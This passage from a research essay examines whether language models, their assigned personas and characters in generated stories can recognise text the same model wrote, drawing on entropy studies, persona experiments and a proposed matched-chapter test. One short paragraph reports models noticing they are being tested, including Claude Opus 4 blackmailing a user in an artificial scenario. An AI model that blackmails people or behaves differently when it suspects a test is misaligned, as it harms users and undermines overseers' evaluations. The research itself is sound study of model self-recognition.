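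G. checked whether another persona could replace the Assistant in the comparison. For each judge, G. ranked the Assistant and 22 alternatives by how strongly they correlated with the judge's claims. The Assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, whereas chance would put it there for about one in eight. This makes it an unusually good reference for these personas, though not always the best one.

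For judges similar to the Assistant, the entropy difference ranked between 15th and 22nd out of 23, partly because subtracting two nearly equal entropies leaves mostly noise. G. also tried the base model as the reference, on the theory that the network simulates the Assistant as a departure from its original predictions. The base model ranked between 11th and 19th, so it didn't solve the problem.

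### An untested Bayesian explanation

G. suggests that the model may be doing something like Bayesian inference about which character is writing. The system message would make the model expect one character, such as the pirate. As the model reads the summary, it would compare how likely each character is to have written those words. It would answer "Me" if the pirate remains the most likely writer and "Someone else" if another character becomes more likely.

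On its own, this account predicts that the pirate would compare itself with the actual writer, a comparison that fails for distinctive judges. G. therefore proposes that the pirate can compare itself only with the Assistant. The pirate instruction shifts the model's activations away from where they would be for the Assistant, and the model might be able to undo that shift to recover the Assistant's predictions. It has no instruction for becoming the dragon, so it can't easily recover the dragon's predictions. Since a dragon's summary sounds far more like a pirate's than like the Assistant's, the pirate claims to have written it.

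G. presents this explanation as speculation and says that the paper doesn't test it directly. It accounts well for the pirate's mistaken claims but less well for the dragon's refusals. If the dragon's hypothetical advantage of 0.2 nats over the Assistant were a difference in surprise per token, it would add up to 6 nats over a 30-token summary. From even odds, that would make the dragon about 400 times as likely as the Assistant to be the writer. A judge using exact Bayesian inference would then claim the pirate's text almost every time, unless its prior odds were strongly against having written it.

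The explanation also relies on entropy as a stand-in for surprise, but a likelihood ratio depends only on surprise. G. reports likelihood ratios only for each persona compared with the Assistant on that persona's own text, so the explanation has not been tested with likelihood ratios across the rest of the matrix, as it has with entropy.

The Assistant denies writing memorized texts despite their low entropy, so entropy alone can't decide authorship. G. also found that Llama can identify famous human authors from a few snippets, apparently using some of the same layers and token positions as when it recognizes its own text. Self-recognition might therefore be ordinary author identification in which the suspected author is the model itself. An interesting test would be to ask the Shakespeare persona whether it wrote a real Shakespeare sonnet, which would match the persona's voice but wasn't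 written by a language model. The matrix doesn't include this case because it contains only summaries written by personas.

G.'s steering experiment gives some causal evidence about what the judgment depends on. About 90% of the effect of steering along the entropy direction came from a component of that direction that tracks the average entropy of the preceding context. This fits the idea that the model judges a text against expectations set earlier in the context, which is also where a system message assigns a persona. But the experiment used 20 of the model's own summaries and 20 human ones without varying the persona, so it doesn't show whether a model playing a pirate, for example, still judges text against the Assistant's predictions.

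### The Assistant's place among characters

All these authorship figures come from one 2024 model judging single sentences, and apart from the steering, the evidence is correlational. Other models could produce a very different matrix. Most of those Bai and colleagues tested rarely claimed any text even without a persona, so their matrices might consist almost entirely of denials. Studies of other models support the idea that the Assistant has a special position, but they didn't test authorship recognition, so they don't replicate G.'s result.

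In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including reviewer and leviathan. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions. For each role, they averaged the activations for the answers that expressed it, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

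The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, compared with at least 27% from either end on the next nine directions. The researchers then defined an Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average for the roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to identify as someone else, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

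These findings make it more plausible that a persona's distance from the Assistant affects what the model does. They fit less well with G.'s description of the Assistant as the fixed origin from which all personas depart, because the Assistant sits at an extreme rather than at the center. One can describe any set of points by their distances from any member of the set, so calling the Assistant the origin explains the results only if the network itself uses it that way. Post-training may not have created the axis, since the base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions when it read the post-trained model's answers.

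Lu and colleagues also found that models drift away from the Assistant character when users are emotionally vulnerable or press them to reflect on their own workings. If recognition follows the character, this drift might change which texts a model identifies as its own, even when nobody has assigned it a persona. Repeating the authorship question throughout a long conversation would be a simple way to test this.

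The Bayesian explanation also requires the Assistant to remain accessible while the model plays someone else. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found some evidence for this in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a much smaller model. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into a few active features, many of which people can interpret. They compared the default Assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories the model wrote on request.

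The personas shared 30 features with the Assistant in the early layers the researchers examined, 44 in the middle layers and 24 in the late layers, while the stories shared one, seven and four. When the researchers strengthened certain early features, the Assistant reappeared and began commenting on the role, in most cases after the persona had already replied. An assigned persona thus seems to leave part of the Assistant available, though this doesn't mean that the model uses that part to judge authorship.

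In stories, by contrast, the features that brought out the Assistant were absent in the middle and late layers. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had found only five such features in the middle layer and two in the late one. If the pattern holds more generally, a pirate in a story may be less connected to the Assistant than a pirate created by a system message, and G.'s results for assigned personas may not apply to characters in stories.

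## Could a generated character work out that its context came from the same model?

A figure in a story has even less to go on than a persona. No system message tells the model who the figure is, and the question of who wrote the surrounding text may never come up. For the detective in a model's novel to work out where the earlier chapters came from, five things have to be true:

1. The chapters contain evidence of who wrote them.
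2. The network computes something from that evidence.
3. The result can affect the lines that the network writes for the detective.
4. The detective can entertain the idea that a language model wrote the chapters.
5. The detective can get from "a machine wrote this" to "the model now producing me wrote this".

If one of these is false, the detective may still make the claim, but not because of who wrote the chapters.

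### Evidence in the text

Prose by post-trained models usually contains plenty of evidence of its origin. The best current models can tell it from human prose almost without error, and they also recognize the styles of models from the largest laboratories.

A base model's own text is a harder case. If the model has learned only one way of predicting prose, and knows as much when it writes a token as when it reads that token afterward, its own text and human text look equally likely to it, however much it reads. The second condition may not hold, because some things are easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of a large number, as Hubinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an analysis of how to use pure predictors safely.

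Suppose a base model is continuing a mathematics textbook. It reads "2,491 is the product of" and writes "43 and 57". Multiplying two numbers is easier than finding factors in one step, so the model may now compute that 43 times 57 is 2,451. (The right factors are 47 and 53.) If it expected the textbook to be right 99% of the time, but its own guesses are right 20% of the time, it will find an error in 80% of its runs after expecting one in 1%. Its belief in a careful author falls on average, which couldn't happen to the exact Bayesian reasoner of the earlier toy case. A real model can therefore have evidence about its own text that it couldn't have used to write better text.

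Mistakes in fiction can have the same effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes stories that janus, who wrote *Simulators*, generated with GPT-3. The characters sometimes came to suspect that some kind of fiction engine was writing them. According to janus, this happened most often after the model made a mistake, such as giving a character in a Victorian story a cell phone. The model then continued the text as if a person had written it. A person who puts a phone in a Victorian story probably intends a dream, a simulation or science fiction, so the characters began to discuss whether their world was real. Better models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so their characters have fewer clues.

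### What the network computes

Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as inferring which hidden states of the world most likely produced the text it has been given. When a reader objected that this was an extremely strong claim, the reply was that nobody expected the network to literally perform this inference, and that the description was a way of thinking about how a predictor might work. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a network computes about the source of its context.

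Post-trained models do compute something about whether a text is their own, since the larger ones are less uncertain while reading their own replies. G. and Lindsey traced how this develops in OLMo-3 32B, using a checkpoint from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn or without chat formatting, the difference was reversed. Direct preference optimization made entropy lower on the model's own text in all three settings, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap, most strongly outside the assistant's turn. So a model would implicitly recognize its own chapter pasted into a user's message only if it had gone through the later stages.

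Chat formatting alone doesn't explain these differences. In a control experiment, the same post-trained model read conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The model represented surprise and entropy along nearly unrelated directions in the two conditions. This is a better comparison than chat replies versus web text, but Qwen-2.5-3B is a far smaller model, and its replies may have differed in quality as much as in authorship.

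The network may still be detecting familiarity rather than authorship, but that might be enough for the detective, as long as the result appears in the dialogue.

### From the network to the character's lines

A network can have information that a character lacks. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a user asks about the 2024 Olympics, the network can answer as Bob, who doesn't know, even though the network has the answer. Similarly, to write a fictional detective in 1890 well, the network has to leave out everything it has learned about language models, including any sign that one wrote the previous chapter.

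Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar problem with simulated people who might notice flaws in their world. The model determines what these people perceive, so it could make them miss the flaws. They suspect that this would make the simulation less accurate, so they leave open whether a model would do it.

There is some evidence that information can cross from one speaker to another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that stops just before the result of a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant will work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, the Assistant must help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it systematically favored the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.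 Claude was writing the user's words, so something specific to the Assistant had affected what another speaker said. A preference isn't a judgment about authorship, but the result makes it more plausible that such a judgment could appear in a fictional detective's lines.

Training can also create a link between a model's state and its reports. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on conversations with four turns: a user's prompt, the model's answer, a question about the model itself, and its reply. At first, the models rarely answered such questions well. Training also changed the facts the questions were about, so the researchers took the correct reply from the model's current state instead of an old label. After training, the reports followed the current state and mostly matched it even where it had moved away from the old label.

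The link has direct support in the Assistant's case, including the stored intentions that Llama uses when someone asks about inserted words. But the Assistant was answering a direct question in these experiments. We can only infer from leaks like the one in the coin flip that the same information could reach a character in a story.

### Thinking of the hypothesis

The GPT-3 stories show that a character can at least express the idea. In the most striking, a Harry Potter fan fiction, Professor Quirrell explains a kind of magic that creates books with many possible storylines and "spirits" who exist only on the page. Astral Codex Ten calls the story a "rigged demo". Janus picked favorite continuations over a long session in Loom, a program that arranges alternatives in a branching tree, and the article then quoted the best passages. The story shows what GPT-3 could write, but not how often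 its characters talked like this.

Chakrabarti (2023), in *Situational awareness example*, collected similar cases from code-davinci-002, another early OpenAI model. Characters sometimes asked whether they were in a simulation after oddities had built up in the text, but they rarely pursued the idea unless he prompted them further. Mentioning simulations or *The Matrix* was the easiest way to get characters to raise the question, and in one experiment his opening lines had the characters announce that they were simulated. He calls his observations "weak hunches" and notes that the training data is full of stories about simulated worlds. He did not compare these cases with ones that had human-written openings, so the characters may have been following a familiar plot.

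The forum page for the essay by Marks and colleagues describes pretrained models as "not self-locating unless the prompt specifically induces it", which fits these anecdotes, but also as knowing a fair amount about language models from their training data. In 2024, Laine and colleagues tested 16 base and chat models on such knowledge in *Me, Myself, and AI*. All beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline.

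Post-trained assistants now voice a related suspicion, that they are being tested, even when no plot prompts it. Nadeau gives several examples in *AI pulls back the curtain*. Their responses vary. QwQ-32B, asked to help intimidate a Black family, speculated that the user might be testing it and refused. Claude Opus 4 noticed that a scenario was artificial and blackmailed the user anyway.

Many characters could consider the hypothesis that their context came from the same model that generates them, if their setting allows it. A present-day detective may have heard of language models, but a detective in 1890 could only suspect a demon, a dream or a novelist.

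### From "a machine" to "this model"

When early models did identify the source of their own text, they tended to get the details wrong. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, then wrote that the text was an example of output from a language model. It did this because its training data included web pages about its predecessor, GPT-2, and many of the looping texts on the web were GPT-2 samples that people had posted to discuss this fault. In one example published by Astral Codex Ten, GPT-3 wrote "and" on line after line, then continued with a sentence about an essay on how to use GPT-2, which correctly linked the text to a language model but named the wrong one.

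Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar with text-davinci-002, an early assistant-style version of GPT-3. At zero temperature, it wrote a bland article on the future of AI. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, it continued with "an AI writer", but when they put the same words at the start, it gave the name Sophia. Either the article itself or the position of the phrase may have changed the answer, and they warn that post-training could have biased the model toward calling itself an AI. The answer "an AI writer" also doesn't identify the article's author as the same model that is writing the continuation.

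To work that out, the detective would also need to know which model wrote the chapters and which model is writing the detective. The Assistant can do this indirectly by recognizing a known model's style, because it may have learned its own name from training or a system message. A base model can't use this route, because its training data predates it and so can't contain its texts.

But in most stories, one author writes both the narration and the dialogue, so a detective who suspects that a machine wrote the narration would naturally assume that the same machine is writing his thoughts. He is right if the model wrote the whole book. He would make the same assumption, wrongly, if another model had written the first ten chapters and the present model had taken over a page ago. To tell the two situations apart, he would need evidence of the handover, such as a change of style.

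If the detective says "a language model is producing my words", he is always right, because a model is producing them. He would be right even if he got the idea from science fiction rather than from evidence, so only a claim about the earlier text can show whether he has detected anything.

### Can a character know anything apart from the network?

One objection is that the question is confused, because the detective is just words and the network does all the computing. On the simulator view, the network has no beliefs about who it is, and a character has beliefs in the sense that the text presents it as having them. Marks and colleagues largely agree. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the characters it writes, including the Assistant. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network to write many characters, and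 post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of how an AI assistant behaves.

A story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C illustrates the division between author and character. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. If a detective in a generated story remarks that a machine wrote chapter three, the remark is just as ambiguous. The plot may call for it, or the network may have detected something about chapter three that affected the line. The remark alone doesn't show which. On this view, a character "knows" that its context is machine-written if its lines depend on the source of the context in the right way, and we can test this without deciding what the network believes.

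Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behavior comes from the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is the shoggoth of popular imagery, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. In between, a simple mechanism might pick whichever character suits the moment. There could also be a character behind the Assistant, like an actor behind a role, or an implied author with plans for the story. If the network is like an operating system, the detective would have whatever knowledge the text implied. An implied author who knew that a machine had written the book could let him find out in the last chapter, or prevent him from ever finding out.

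G. and Lindsey argue that post-training changes the relationship between the network and the Assistant more deeply, from simulation to what they call enaction. During pretraining, the network's outputs never affect its next input, so modeling their consequences doesn't help it. Post-training usually trains only the Assistant's words, often according to whether they succeed at a task. This might lead the network to stop predicting the Assistant as a separate character and start acting as the Assistant, with its internal states determining what it will say. It should then recognize when it is acting, become more certain while it acts and form firmer plans. G. and Lindsey report evidence for all three. They suggest that entropy measures how hard it is for a model to simulate anyone other than itself.

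The main difficulty is that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization are enough to produce the effect, although neither requires on-policy text. If recognition developed because a model benefits from knowing that its outputs will become its inputs, we would expect it to need training in which this happens. G. and Lindsey reply that confidence in the Assistant's turns could reinforce itself. This is plausible, but it also explains the drop in entropy without recognition. G. and Lindsey leave open whether reinforcement learning on a model's own output, which widened the gap in OLMo, could produce a different kind of recognition.

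Observations outside the Assistant's turns are mixed on whether the model acts as a pure predictor there. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated them as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file, much as a base model would. But the coin-flip result is hard to reconcile with a pure predictor. So is the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed the subject every time it received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, also without chat formatting. Defenders of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits affect other text too. Marks and colleagues consider this possible and don't think these observations settle the question.

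Even if enaction is right, it doesn't help the detective much. The Assistant would have a special relation to the network, but the network would still have to use computation to simulate other characters, including the detective. This is a reason to test characters one at a time. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* similarly argues that assessing specific characters and fine-tuned versions of a model matters more than assessing the base model they come from.

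### Five cases

The first case is a base model continuing a human novel. Base models show no difference in entropy between their own text and other text, and here the earlier text isn't theirs anyway. The novel's detective will most likely keep working on the case. If another character asks who is writing their story, he will probably answer as people in novels do, by making a joke or by naming God or the author. "A human author" would be correct for the earlier chapters, though he would have said it out of habit. He is likely to be wrong if the novelist planted an anachronism on purpose, because the model may then continue the book as a story about a simulation and have him announce that a machine wrote it.

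If the base model has written the whole novel, the detective's chances of realizing this depend on the sampling temperature. When G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web passages, its entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1 but fell as the text went on at lower temperatures, because predictable tokens accumulated. A novel written at low temperature may therefore drift into the kind of repetition that led GPT-3 to mention language models. At a temperature of 1, the detective would probably need a mistake in the plot to become suspicious. A base model trained on the web of 2026 has seen far more machine-written text than GPT-3 had, so it should need less evidence to suspect a machine, but it would probably still name an older model. It could also mistake a person who writes in refrains for a machine.

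The Assistant reading its own earlier turn is the best-documented case. The turn's text, its label and possibly a stored intention all indicate that the Assistant wrote it, and in some models the label triggers a self-index. A model that relies on the label will say it wrote the turn if asked. This is usually right, because most messages labeled as the Assistant's were written by the same model. It is wrong when a developer has edited the turn, or when an application has switched models mid-conversation and passed on the earlier replies. G. and Lindsey caution that they haven't tested agents, whose contexts mix their own words with documents and tool output.

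Nobody has directly measured whether a pirate persona would claim text written by the Assistant, because G. didn't include the plain Assistant among the 22 writers in the persona matrix. But the librarian and the professor write much like the Assistant, and judges from the pirate's group almost never claimed text from theirs. The pirate would therefore probably say that someone else wrote the Assistant's text. A different character did write it, but the same network generated both characters. A professor persona would probably claim the text, which would be correct about the network but would mistake the Assistant's writing for the professor's own.

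There is implicit evidence for this case too. G. and Lindsey had Llama write under eight personas and then read each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the writer and reader were both the default Assistant, higher when both were the same other character, and highest when they differed. So when the pirate reads the Assistant's text, the network treats it as less familiar than the pirate's own, although it wrote both. These results don't show whether the network also keeps a trace of the common source. The entropy pattern was much weaker in the base model.

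When the Assistant writes a detective story, the context contains the user's request and the label of the assistant's turn, so the network has little need to study the style to infer that an AI probably wrote the story. But characters don't normally know about the request that produced them, and a good writer maintains that ignorance. The detective will therefore say nothing about language models unless the user asks for a story in which characters can discover that they were generated, and then he will say whatever the story needs. His claim would depend on the request, not on who wrote the earlier chapters. If the user had pasted a human-written chapter into the assistant's turn and asked for the same kind of story, he would claim just as confidently that a machine had written it.

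I have found no direct evidence for this last case.

### A test with matched contexts

A test of whether such a character detects anything would vary the source of the context and keep everything else the same. The researchers could collect chapters published after the model's training data ended, so that it can't have memorized them. The model would write a counterpart to each chapter from an outline, with the same events, period, point of view and length. Both versions would then lead into an identical passage in which a friend asks the detective who he thinks wrote the story up to that morning. The question has to be about the earlier text because the model writes the detective's reply in both conditions, so a claim that it wrote his words would be true in both.

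Suppose there are 200 chapters by the model and 200 by humans, and the detective attributes 60 of the model's chapters (30%) to a language model. If he also attributes 60 of the human chapters to one, he has detected nothing, and his 60 correct claims are luck. If he attributes only 10 of the human chapters (5%) to one, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 32. He is then six times as likely to make the claim about a model's chapter as about a human one, so when half the chapters come from the model, his claims are right 86% of the time instead of 50%. He still misses 70% of the model's chapters, so his balanced accuracy is 62.5%.

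A difference between human and model chapters doesn't show that he has recognized this model in particular. For that, the test needs chapters by a second model. These invented figures show how often he might say that the model now writing him also wrote the earlier chapters:

| Source of the chapters | Fixed habit | Detects machine text | Detects this model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 5% | 5% |
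| Another model | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| The same model | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A good test would have both models write chapters and both continue all of them. Suppose model A's prose sounds more artificial, so detectives written by either model attribute 40% of A's chapters and 20% of B's to their own model. If only A were tested, it would seem to recognize its own work. But across both models, the detectives claim an average of 30% of their own model's chapters and 30% of the other's, so there is no recognition.

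Researchers have to judge how closely to match the chapters, because removing every difference between the versions would leave nothing to detect. If the model's chapters contain loops and stray cell phones, the detective may be noticing bad editing rather than recognizing the model's writing, so researchers should run the test with and without such mistakes. They should also compare chapters that are equally predictable to the model, to see whether the detective can use anything besides predictability to tell them apart.

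Waiting for characters to raise the subject themselves would take much more data. A test needs only about 35 chapters per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 5%. It needs about 1,500 per condition if characters mention a machine author unprompted in 1% of the model's chapters and 0.2% of the human-written ones.

A narrow search of arXiv found no study that has put this question to a character in a story, though one may exist under another name. The closest result is G.'s steering experiment. Before steering, the plain Assistant claimed to have written its own summaries far more often than human ones. By the standard used here, that counts as detection, at least of machine text. When steered toward low entropy, it claimed even more of its own summaries but also nearly all of the human ones, so it no longer detected anything.
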